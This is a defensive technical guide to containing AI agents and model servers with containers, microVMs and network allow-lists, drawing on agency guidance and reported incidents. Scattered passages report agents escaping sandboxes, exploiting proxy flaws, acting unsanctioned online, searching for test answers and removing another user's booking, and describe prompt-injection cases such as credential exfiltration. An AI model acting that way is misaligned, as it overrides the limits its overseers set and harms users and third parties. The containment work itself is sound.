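# Containing AI Workloads with Hardened Containers and Network Allow-Lists

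## What containers, sandboxes and allow-lists do

A developer gives a bug report to a coding agent, a language model with tools to run code, edit files and call services. The agent reads the source files, installs a library that the tests need, writes a short script to reproduce the fault and changes the program until the tests pass. Nobody has reviewed the script or the library, and the library's installer runs code of its own. All this happens on a laptop that stores the developer's passwords and the keys to the company's servers and has an open network connection.

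A workload is a running job and the software it needs, such as a test run or a model server, which loads a model and answers requests to it. Organisations use two kinds of control to try to limit the damage a workload can do. They run it in a sandbox, usually built from a container or a virtual machine, which restricts what the code inside can read, change and connect to. They also give it an allow-list, a list of permitted network destinations, and block all others.

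A language model only returns text, and a surrounding program, the agent runtime, acts on it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the runtime looks for tool calls in the model's text, executes them, adds the results to the list of messages, and calls the model again. The dangerous part therefore happens in ordinary programs, which the operating system can restrict regardless of what the model has read. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied usually have written security instructions as well, but only the model interprets those, and later text in its input can override them.

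### Processes, the kernel and system calls

A process is a running program. It has its own memory and runs under a user account. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls hardware, memory, files and network access. The processor runs the kernel in a privileged mode and ordinary programs in a restricted mode, so none of the hundreds of processes running on a laptop can operate the disk or network card directly.

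A process that needs something from outside its own memory makes a system call, a request to the kernel. To open a file, it places the call's number and the file's name where the kernel will read them, then triggers a switch into privileged mode. The kernel finds the file, checks its permissions against the process's account, and returns either a handle to the file or an error. Linux has more than three hundred system calls, including ones for managing files, memory, connections and new processes.

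The coding agent's script runs under the developer's account, so by default the kernel gives it the same access as the developer, including access to the server keys. The permission check doesn't distinguish between a script the developer wrote and one the agent wrote.

### Namespaces, control groups and the shared kernel

Linux namespaces restrict what a process sees. Every process belongs to one namespace of each kind, and the kernel consults that membership when it answers a call. There are eight kinds, of which four matter most here:

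- The mount namespace determines the tree of files. If the operator builds a tree from the project folder and the programming tools and leaves out the home folder, a request for the keys comes back as "no such file".
- The process-ID namespace hides other processes, so that a script cannot list or stop them.
- The user namespace lets a process act as administrator inside the container while the kernel treats it as an unprivileged account outside.
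- The network namespace has its own interfaces, addresses, routes and firewall rules. A new one contains only a loopback interface, over which the processes inside can talk to one another, and it stays cut off until someone attaches a virtual cable to the host.

The other four cover the host name, messages between processes, certain clocks and the view of control groups. Namespaces hide only what the operator doesn't share with the container. If the operator mounts the whole home folder for convenience, the script inside the container can again read any keys stored there.

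Control groups limit how much of a machine's resources processes can use, but not what data they can read. The operator puts the job's processes in a group and sets limits for it. If the group reaches its processor limit, the kernel makes its processes wait. If it reaches its memory limit, the kernel tries to free some memory and, if that fails, kills a process in the group. If it reaches its limit on the number of processes, the next attempt to start one fails. A runaway test then stalls its own job, and the rest of the machine stays usable.

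A container is a group of processes that a tool such as Docker has started with separate namespaces, control-group limits and a packaged set of files, usually with a system-call filter and fewer privileges than an administrator would have. The Linux kernel has no single container object. Hardening a container means removing more of what the job does not need.

All containers on a machine make their system calls to the same kernel. Sharing a kernel lets them start quickly and use little memory, since no second operating system has to boot, but it is also their main weakness. The kernel that enforces the namespaces has tens of millions of lines of source code (most of them in hardware drivers), and a flaw in how it handles one permitted call can give code in a container control of the kernel, the host and every other container there.

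A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor uses special support in the processor to run a complete guest operating system, with its own memory and simulated disks and network cards. When a script in the guest opens a file, the guest's kernel handles the request. The host receives only requests to the simulated hardware, such as to read a disk block or send a packet. Code that takes over the guest's kernel therefore controls the guest, but it must exploit another flaw, in the hypervisor or the simulated devices, to reach the host. The second kernel takes extra memory and time to start. Two compromises between containers and full virtual machines are microVMs, which are virtual machines with few simulated devices, and user-space kernels such as gVisor, which handle most of a container's system calls so that few reach the host.

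### One outbound connection, step by step

Suppose the agent's installer tries to download a library from a public package registry. An operator can block the download at any of its five stages.

1. The installer has a host name, but networks route by numeric address. It sends the name to a server of the DNS, the system that turns a host name into a network address. A DNS server under the operator's control can decline to answer for names that are not on the list. That stops a program which depends on the name. It does nothing about a program that already has the address.
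2. The installer makes system calls to create a socket, the kernel's handle for a connection, and to connect it to the address on port 443, the usual one for encrypted web traffic. The kernel looks for a route in the container's network namespace. Without a route, the call fails and no packet leaves.
3. The first packet travels over the virtual cable to the host, and from the host to the organisation's network. A firewall at either place can compare the packet's address, port and protocol with its rules and drop it. At this stage a firewall works with addresses and has no host name to go by. Large hosting networks put many sites behind the same addresses, so a rule that admits the registry may admit its neighbours as well.
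4. The registry's server replies, and the two sides set up encryption. The installer's opening message in that exchange normally contains the host name in readable form, because the server has to pick the right certificate. A filter that reads this message can refuse by name.
5. The installer sends its request and the server returns the library. Encryption now covers the content, so a firewall along the way can observe addresses, volume and timing and little else. To tell an upload from a download, the operator needs a proxy, a server that makes connections on the workload's behalf, and the proxy has to end the encryption itself and open a second encrypted connection to the registry.

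A proxy can also simplify the earlier stages. The operator removes every route except the one to the proxy. The workload then gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy does the lookup and makes the connection, so the decision to allow or block traffic is made only at the proxy.

Egress is the traffic that leaves a workload, and default deny is a rule that blocks everything not expressly permitted. An outbound connection is one that the workload opens, but data flows both ways over it, because the request carries data out and the response carries data in. A workload allowed to fetch a library from a server can therefore also send data to that server, unless a control at the fifth stage prevents it.

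### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists described this difficulty long before there were agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program, called a service, on confidential data. Lampson assumed that designers already knew well enough how to stop the service from reading or altering anything the customer had not given it access to. The open problem was how to stop it from leaking the data it needed for its work. Lampson wanted to constrain the service "so that it cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller". He pointed out that bad work at least leaves wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

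In Lampson's simplest examples of leaks, the service writes the data to a file in its owner's directory or sends a message to a process that the owner controls. Less obviously, it can encode data in the bill for its work, since the owner must get a copy. It can open and close files in a pattern, so that another program receives one bit at a time by checking whether a file is locked. Or it can vary how heavily it loads the machine while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson observed that this last channel works reliably, though perhaps very slowly, as long as the service has any effect on performance. He called such paths covert channels, meaning ways of passing information through something not meant to carry it.

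The simplest solution he considered was total isolation: "A confined program shall make no calls on any other program." He called this quite impractical because it rules out even requests to the kernel, which he called the "supervisor". He instead proposed a transitivity rule, under which any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. For the remaining channels, he proposed that the customer determine what goes into them and the supervisor enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. A less demanding option, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to limit how much the covert channels can carry.

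Lampson offered this as a plausibility argument, not a proof. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

His scheme fits the coding agent closely. The sandbox corresponds to the protection he took as given, and the allow-list deals with the leak. Each entry on the list permits a call to another program, so the transitivity rule applies. No operator can confine a public package registry, so listing one means trusting it and everything it can pass data to. Covert channels also remain, because containers on one machine compete for the same disks and processor caches. Control groups reduce that interference but do not eliminate it.

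The service Lampson described in 1973 had an owner who was waiting for the data. An agent may have no such owner, but an outsider can take the owner's place through prompt injection, which means planting text in the model's input that makes it follow the outsider's instructions.

### The official guidance, from model servers to agents

In a single bullet point, *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) advises operators to sandbox the environment that runs the models within hardened containers or virtual machines, monitor the network and configure firewalls with allow-lists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies presented these steps as existing good practice and tied each one to an item in CISA's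 general security goals for all organisations: separate user and privileged accounts, log collection and network segmentation. They gave no settings and no measurements of how much each step helps.

The NSA and its partners wrote the guidance for organisations that run AI systems built by someone else, on their own premises or in a private cloud, and above all for those in high-threat, high-value environments. It does not cover organisations that only use an AI system operated by another company. The adversary throughout is an intruder who wants to steal data or the model's weights (its learned numbers) or to use the system for their own purposes. The emergency disconnection in the guidance therefore cuts inbound connections to the model, but for an agent that runs unreviewed code, outbound connections matter at least as much.

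On 1 May 2026, as CISA (2026) announced, the same agencies without the FBI issued guidance on agents. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) treats the agent itself as a possible source of harm, whether because somebody has manipulated it or because it pursues its goal in a way its developers did not expect. Several recommendations bear directly on containment:

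- Put high-risk agents in separate domains, and isolate agents in enclaves from which they cannot write to the logs.
- Restrict tools to an approved list of tools and versions, and verify them regularly.
- Require human review or approval where an error would cost a lot, with network egress among the examples.
- Test regularly whether the agent can get past communication barriers, monitors and other safeguards.
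- Use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

It is hard for a person to approve every outbound connection from an agent that opens hundreds in an afternoon. An allow-list is probably the workable form of human approval, since a person approves each destination once, in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that "incomplete or outdated" allow lists may give agents more access than intended. An outdated list can do this because an entry may remain after the job that needed it has ended. An incomplete list would do this only if the system permits anything not on the list. Under default deny, it would break the job instead of widening the agent's access.

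Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed with interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which models had taken unsanctioned or unintended actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency recommended robust sandboxes for higher-risk agents and network controls that deny connectivity by default where possible, with allow-lists or service-aware proxies for the connections a task requires. It advised operators to keep the agent's execution, the supporting infrastructure and the model server separate where they can. It told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards inside a model or agent framework, and warned that an agent may discover weaknesses in the controls around it.

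The newest official guidance starts from that possibility. On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in what they call "super intelligence" training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices are meant for organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. The agencies ask for single-use infrastructure where possible and a strict allow-list, with permitted traffic routed through a monitored gateway. They also ask operators to check that the egress allow-list, logging and shutdown mechanisms work before anyone restarts agents after an incident.

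Operators should also build their controls expecting that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" (quoted in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*). This goes well beyond the 2024 advice, which treated the sandbox as one good practice among many. The National Law Review also calls the October document the first government effort on the risks of agents, which cannot be right because the NSA and CISA had already co-written the May guidance.

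The October text defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's controls, and it counts actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed. The distinction helps an investigator afterwards, but a network namespace or firewall applies the same rule to a connection regardless of who prompted it.

### What each control leaves to the other

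For the coding agent, the sandbox limits which files the script can open on the laptop, which processes it can disturb and how much memory it can use. The allow-list limits which network destinations the script can reach. Both are needed, because a script in a well-built container with an unrestricted connection can still send the project's source code anywhere, and a strict allow-list can't stop a script on an unprotected laptop from deleting the home folder.

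Neither control checks whether a permitted action is right. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The assistant needed access to the booking system to do its job, so an allow-list would have had to include that system. After a model acted out of bounds in a cyber test run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute stressed that the model had not escaped its sandbox and that the testers had deliberately permitted internet access.

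## Listing what the workload may reach

A container or a firewall enforces decisions that somebody has already made, such as the decision to let a test run use the internet. Operators should make those decisions in writing before they choose any controls. The work takes five steps:

1. List who or what could turn the workload to harm.
2. List what it could damage.
3. Write a table row for every destination the workload needs, with a reason.
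4. Work out where each of those destinations can connect in turn.
5. Remove whatever has no reason, then check whether the remaining access makes theft easy.

### Sources of trouble and what they can damage

Four sources cover most cases:

- A hostile model file or input. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a program loads them, and a malformed request can trigger a flaw in the program that reads it. Either can give an outsider the files and credentials of that program, and a position from which to attack the host.
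- A compromised model server. It has the weights in memory and handles every user's requests. An intruder can copy the weights, read the data of other tenants (customers who share the system) or call internal services that accept the server's credentials.
- An agent misled by prompt injection. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists the usual carriers: hostile repositories and pull requests, commit histories, files of instructions for agents, and responses from tools. The user's credentials and source code are at risk, along with the host.
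- A model that exceeds its instructions to finish a task. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* mentions Claude models that escaped a sandbox to complete a task, or searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test. Such a model can also harm outside parties. In the cyber test by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread over 10 of 122 runs.

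Anthropic also considers the user a source of risk, since the user may be malicious, careless or deceived. In February 2026 one of its researchers emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine setup work but also asked for cloud credentials to be sent out. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeats. The employee had entered the prompt themselves, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect.

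The table is the same whichever of these happens. The operator assumes that something has gone wrong inside the workload and works out what it could then reach, which is often more than the designers intended. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two proprietary agent products. One fixed bugs reported on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The testers showed that an outsider who could only file a bug report could take control of the agent's container and from there reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories the product served. In the second product, a tool for building chatbots, data survived from one container to the next, so one user might find data another had left behind.

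The developers had assumed their cloud infrastructure was secure enough because it already hosted other applications. An operator should therefore also search from inside a running container for storage, credentials and open routes that aren't in any design document, and add them to the table.

### The columns of the table

Each row describes one kind of access to one destination. The direction column shows which side opens the connection, and the next column distinguishes read access from write access. The credential column should also list what else the credential gives access to, since a token issued for one repository often works for all of its owner's repositories. NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with no credentials and adding only those the current task needs, ideally as short-lived tokens from a broker outside the agent's control.

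An allow-list entry for a whole host usually allows too much. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to call Anthropic's API, so its allow-list included the API's address. The same address accepted file uploads to any customer's account, including an attacker's. Anthropic now treats an allow-list entry as granting access to every function at the destination.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) offers a useful measure for the last column, the consequence if misused. It defines the "maximum completed effect" as the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. If a coding agent can propose a change but not merge it, the worst outcome is a bad proposal left for a reviewer. If it can also merge the change, the worst outcome is bad code in the product. Both actions use the same host name, which is another reason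 to give each action its own row.

### Transitive reach

The table lists direct connections. Transitive reach also includes everything the workload could touch by way of the services it is permitted to use. To calculate it, draw a directed graph with a set of nodes V (the workload, the services, the outside world) and a set of edges E. An edge u → v means that u can open a connection to v. The transitive reach of a workload s is then

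R(s) = { v in V, other than s : there is a directed path from s to v }.

Suppose a sandbox has no internet route. Its graph has five nodes (the sandbox, a model server, a package proxy, a public package registry and the rest of the internet) and four edges:

- sandbox → model server
- sandbox → package proxy
- package proxy → public registry
- package proxy → rest of the internet

A sandbox's transitive reach is every node it can connect to, either directly or through other nodes. The search for these nodes starts with the sandbox and adds those it can connect to directly, which are the model server and the package proxy (a server that downloads software libraries on behalf of internal machines). It then adds the nodes those two can connect to, which are the public registry and the rest of the internet. The search ends there because another round adds nothing. The sandbox's transitive reach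 is therefore all four nodes, including the internet, which the operator meant to keep it from reaching.

The workload can follow a path on the graph only if it can make the proxy fetch an arbitrary address, through either an ordinary feature or a flaw. The operator may not know about the flaw. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox through vulnerabilities in a package proxy that nobody had reported. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) says that an allow-list gives a workload "the reach of any destination it can take over".

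Removing either edge breaks the path from the sandbox through the package proxy to the rest of the internet. Without the edge from the sandbox to the proxy, the job cannot install anything. The edge to cut is the one from the proxy to the rest of the internet, because the proxy only needs to reach the registry and the job loses nothing. GitLab likewise recommends limiting a proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves. A firewall outside the proxy should enforce this limit, since an agent that takes over the proxy could change its settings.

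The transitive reach is now the model server, the package proxy and the public registry. The registry is safe to leave only if the proxy cannot publish to it, because a published package runs on the computers of whoever installs it, which in effect adds an edge from the registry to the rest of the internet. GitLab also advises blocking the proxy's administration, configuration and token-refresh functions, which clients don't need to download files. Blocking them leaves the edge from the sandbox in place but gives the workload fewer ways to take over the proxy. A stricter operator could also remove the edge to the registry, but staff would then have to copy approved packages into the proxy whenever a project needed a new library.

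In a large organisation, a graph drawn this way soon includes nearly everything. The operator can apply Lampson's transitivity rule to each service on a path and record which ones are trusted but not confined.

### Reaching a service and being authorised to act on it

Removing edges from the graph would not have prevented the gym-booking incident. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026), an industry group, uses the case to distinguish whether an agent can reach a resource from what it may do once there. The assistant's permissions specified which function of the booking system it could call, but not whose reservation it could change.

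CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) breaks an authorisation decision into four elements: the principal (who is acting), the action, the resource and the conditions, such as time or the sensitivity of the data. For the gym, a sufficient rule would be that this assistant, acting for this customer, may cancel this customer's bookings during the agreed period. The booking system has to check this rule because a firewall can't enforce it. If the system has no such check, as the gym's did not, the operator can put a checking proxy in front of it, require a person to approve each cancellation, or delete the row from the list.

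Authority must also not grow as one agent passes work to another. If a person has permissions A₀, the agent has A₁, and a helper that the agent starts has A₂, CoSAI requires A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀ and recommends that the set shrink at each step. The package proxy in the example violates this rule because it acts on the sandbox's request with its own, wider network access, which makes the path to the internet dangerous.

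### How Anthropic sets limits for three products

Anthropic divides the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage one could do. By its account, training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows with each new kind of access. It also counts the cost of not deploying a useful agent, and a company that sells agents has an interest in rating that cost highly. Its limits differ by product:

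- The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's computer. The main things to protect are Anthropic's own infrastructure and other customers, so most of the work before launch went into network configuration, authentication between internal services and similar matters.
- Claude Code works on a developer's own machine. At first it asked for approval before every write, command and network connection, and users approved about 93% of the requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that permits reading, permits writing inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. The number of requests fell by 84%.
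- Claude Cowork serves office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge whether a shell command is safe. It executes code in a virtual machine that contains the folder the user selects, and the user's credentials stay outside.

Anthropic therefore sets the boundary partly by what the agent can damage and partly by how well its user can supervise it. A reach table would raise questions about two of these designs. Claude Code's sandbox permits reading, but NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the project folder because a developer's machine holds many keys. Anthropic's remedy for the emailed prompt also includes blocking access to the credentials folder. Cowork's local tool servers, the programs that connect it to other software on the computer, now run outside the virtual machine because running them inside made them brittle and hard to audit. Each server gives the agent access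 to whatever that server can reach.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and it cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow. An outsider who gets text in front of the agent can therefore instruct it to send them the private data over the external connection. Removing any one of the three capabilities blocks this attack, because the outsider then has no way to make the request, no private data to take, or no way to get the data out.

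Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers an agent that has no network access but can delete files. An agent may change which properties it has during a session. For example, it could read the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

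When a task needs all three properties, Meta asks for supervision, through human approval or another reliable check. Human approval looks weak for this purpose. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers in an Anthropic study refused a clearly dangerous command that the researchers had slipped into a session. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, would have blocked 89%.

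Anthropic claims a stronger result against prompt injection. It says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models. If the attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate as high as about 0.4%. But runs of the same scenario are not independent, and if they tend to end alike, the limit is closer to 4%. An attacker can also pick a scenario outside the set. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that a researcher did so within weeks and succeeded in three or four out of five runs, on very small samples.

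Removing one of the three seems safer. Willison considers the outbound route by far the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, released in June 2026, takes this approach. It limits outbound requests by fixed rules, but planted text could still distort an answer.

### The table for three workloads

A model server that only answers requests has a short table.

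| Destination | Direction | Read or write | Credential | Reason | Consequence if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request gateway | In | Reads requests, writes answers | Server's certificate | Serves users | One user's data appears in another's answer |
| Weights store | Out, at start only | Read | Token for one model, valid until loading ends | Loads the model | Theft of that model's weights |
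| Log collector | Out | Write, append only | Token for this server | Monitoring | False entries, or users' text in the logs |

This workload can't avoid private data or untrusted content, because users' requests contain both. It can run without any outbound route to the internet, and the operator then only has to check that the weights store and log collector don't provide one. The program that displays the answers needs its own table, because it can also send data out. Willison describes how an agent's messages to its user in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could contain external images, and opening such a message sent data to an outside server.

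The coding agent needs packages and a repository.

| Destination | Direction | Read or write | Credential | Reason | Consequence if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package proxy | Out | Read | Download-only token | Installs libraries | A hostile library runs in the sandbox |
| Project repository | Out | Read, and write draft proposals | Token for this repository, valid for one task | Fetches code, returns the fix | Secrets in a proposal, or a bad change awaiting review |
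| Model server | Out | Writes prompts, reads answers | Token for this session | Runs the agent's model | Source code reaches the model's operator |
| Project folder | Local | Read and write | None | Edits and tests the code | Lost or altered work |

The operator can't completely remove any of the three dangerous properties. Meta describes an internal coding agent that avoids untrusted content by filtering everything it reads by author, but an agent that installs public packages and reads bug reports from strangers can't do that. The operator can limit the other two properties by giving the agent one project's code and no other secrets, and by allowing outbound connections only to the proxy, the repository and the model server.

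The repository token matters most here. Willison describes a GitHub tool that could read public bug reports, read private repositories and publish pull requests, so a stranger's bug report could cause the agent to publish private code. Limiting the token to one repository prevents this, as long as everyone who can read that repository is allowed to see its code.

The third workload is a test of a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off.

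| Destination | Direction | Read or write | Credential | Reason | Consequence if misused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice targets | Out | Read and write | Invented accounts, valid only there | The test itself | Damage to disposable machines |
| Model server | Out | Writes prompts, reads answers | Token for this run | Runs the model | An attack on the server that holds the weights |
| Results folder | In, the scorer collects | Read | None inside the sandbox | Scoring | Falsified results |
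| Open internet | Out | Read and write | None | Tools and realistic conditions | Attacks on real people and organisations |

This workload does not need private data, since the testers can invent every account and file. Whether it needs the open internet is more debatable. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to learn whether they could be misused for cyberattacks. According to Out-Law, the institute had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. Such an instruction would have been easy to add, but it would not have reliably restricted the agents, especially with some of the models' safeguards disabled. If the agents only need tools and documentation, the testers can copy those in beforehand and remove the internet from the list.

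A test that keeps the row satisfies both Willison's criterion and Meta's rule because the agent has no private data, but the agent can still attack third parties. Both rules deal mainly with what an outsider can make an agent do, and Meta warns that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

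## Choosing between containers and virtual machines

A table of permitted access is accurate only while the workload stays inside its boundary. If the coding agent's script takes over the laptop's kernel, it can read the server keys even if the table doesn't list them. The available boundaries differ mainly in how much software must be free of flaws to prevent such a takeover. The comparison below uses the same example for each boundary, in which the agent's test script opens one file in the project folder.

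### Process restrictions and ordinary containers

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets an ordinary process give up some of its own access without an administrator's help. A launcher lists the folders a script may read or write, applies the list to itself, and then starts the script, which inherits the list and cannot loosen it. When the script opens a file, the kernel checks the account's permissions as usual, then refuses the call if the list doesn't cover the file's folder.

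*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) builds a sandbox for agents' commands from Landlock and two related kernel features. One is a filter that refuses certain system calls outright. The other pauses a call while a supervisor process outside the sandbox decides how to handle it. The supervisor makes decisions that depend on details known only at run time, such as a connection's destination address. It can also redirect a write to a copy of the file, so the user can later keep or discard the changes.

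Sandlock's boundary holds only if the script cannot exploit any flaw in the host kernel, the supervisor or the agent runtime that starts them. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel vulnerabilities from Sandlock's protections and say that a microVM is still the right choice where hostile tenants share a machine. They ran ten checks, such as reading outside the permitted folders and connecting to an unlisted host, and all ten results matched the rules. This is evidence that the rules work, but the checks did not include deliberate attempts to get around them.

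In an ordinary container, the host kernel still handles the call, but looks for the file in the container's mount namespace. The operator relies on the host kernel, on correct container settings, and on the container runtime, the program that sets up the namespaces. The runtime usually has administrator rights on the host, so a flaw in it can be as bad as one in the kernel.

A container isn't obviously stronger than a policy enforced inside the kernel, such as Apple's Seatbelt. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, treats containers as weaker than microVMs but leaves open how in-kernel policies compare. The argument for ranking containers higher is that they have separate process lists, separate networks and control groups. Sandlock counts memory by watching system calls, and Wang and Zheng concede that control groups hold up better against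 a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory.

### gVisor's user-space kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry. When the script tries to open the file, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it. The Sentry has the container's files fetched by a helper, the Gofer, which *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) describes as a proxy that forwards the container's file requests to the host. The Gofer opens the file and the script receives a handle that the Sentry manages.

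A script that exploits a flaw in the Sentry takes over only a program with few permissions. To control the host, it needs another flaw, either in the Gofer or in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry may still call. This makes gVisor safer than an ordinary container, where one kernel flaw is enough. The same paper still ranks gVisor below full virtual machines because gVisor relies on the host's operating system. gVisor also doesn't implement every Linux system call, so some programs that work in Docker fail under it.

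### MicroVMs and separate machines

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, the program that sets up a virtual machine and simulates its devices. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) presents it as Amazon's way of running many customers' short jobs on shared servers. According to *SideKernel*, the commercial agent sandboxes E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use it.

Inside a Firecracker microVM, as in any virtual machine, the guest's own kernel handles the script's call. If the file's contents are already in the guest's memory, the host does nothing. Otherwise, the guest's kernel requests a block from its simulated disk. KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, passes the request to Firecracker, which reads the block from a disk-image file with an ordinary system call. *Firecracker* (2021), a summary of the Amazon paper, describes Firecracker as a layer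 between KVM and the host's system calls.

To reach the host, the script needs a second flaw, which can be in KVM, the monitor or the processor. The monitor's size matters because more code leaves more room for flaws. LWN, a news site about Linux, put the Firecracker monitor at about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. It put QEMU, the usual general-purpose monitor, at well over a million lines of C.

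Kata Containers uses the same kind of boundary but accepts ordinary container images, so operators can keep their existing container tools. It starts each container in a lightweight virtual machine. If an operator shares a host folder with the guest, the program that serves the folder must also be free of flaws.

Very little needs to cross a microVM's boundary. In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) runs each agent job in a Firecracker microVM without a network card. The job can communicate only through a few channels to a program on the host, and its changes to the project come back as a patch that a separate checker approves file by file. Ghosh notes that the system does not record everything that happens inside the microVM or evaluate what the agent sends to a permitted host.

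The strongest boundary is a separate physical machine. The script opens the file using that machine's kernel and disk, and even if it takes over the whole machine, it can reach the operator's other machines only over the network. The operator then relies on the firewall and on every service that accepts connections from the machine. If another job will use the machine later, the machine's firmware, the software built into its hardware, also has to be sound, because altered firmware can survive reinstalling the operating system.

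### What the boundaries cost

Published start-up times vary so much that an operator could use them to support almost any choice. Wang and Zheng timed a one-line command on a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 machine and took the median of 20 runs. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) timed four systems while presenting a competitor, Edera. LWN's figures for Firecracker come from a large server that Amazon rents out whole.

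| System | Start-up time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | About 0.006 s | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker | About 0.26 s | Wang and Zheng |
| Docker | 0.57 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s | *Goldilocks Isolation* |
| Firecracker | About 0.14 s | LWN |

The two Firecracker figures differ by a factor of more than fifteen. LWN's figure is the sum of 12 milliseconds for the monitor and 125 milliseconds for the guest to start its first program, without the time to configure the machine in between. Amazon also removed whatever slowed the guest's kernel. *Goldilocks Isolation* used other hardware, and its developers had little reason to tune Firecracker, a rival system. Its four figures also come from more than one set-up, because the virtual machines ran only on systems with the necessary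 processor support. Wang and Zheng list start-up times for gVisor and Firecracker in a comparison table, but they did not test either system.

These times exclude fetching the software. Ghosh's full test of 13 checks took 28.5 seconds, including the time to download a container image and boot.

Memory figures need similar care. Amazon Web Services (2019) advertised a footprint of under 5 MB per microVM, and LWN's similar figure excludes the guest's own memory, which is usually much larger. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) is a better guide. It describes the sandboxes in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trains agents, on servers that have run stably with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs each. This four-to-one ratio shows what an operator at that scale has managed in practice, but it doesn't measure the overhead of a microVM because the jobs were not identical. The gap exists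 partly because a guest often has more memory than it needs, so its kernel has little reason to release pages it has stopped using. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processor time they had requested, which makes it attractive to run many on each server.

For network and file speed, the evidence is a set of separate tests:

- Sandlock handled as many requests as an unrestricted process when it ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, while Docker managed about 76% as many. When the supervisor had to approve each message, however, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20, and Docker took 19.
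- gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20 to 40% to sequential file reads, according to *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents. The developers considered this acceptable because a model call took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads far more files, and would probably notice.
- Kata Containers served web pages more slowly than two alternatives at almost every file size in *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026). The ordinary container runtime, runc, served about 820 requests a second for small files. That paper also reports Docker and runc as separate systems with different speeds, though Docker normally uses runc, so its figures are hard to interpret.
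- Firecracker's disk was slow in Amazon's original tests. The hardware could perform 340,000 small reads a second, but the monitor handled requests one at a time and fell well short.

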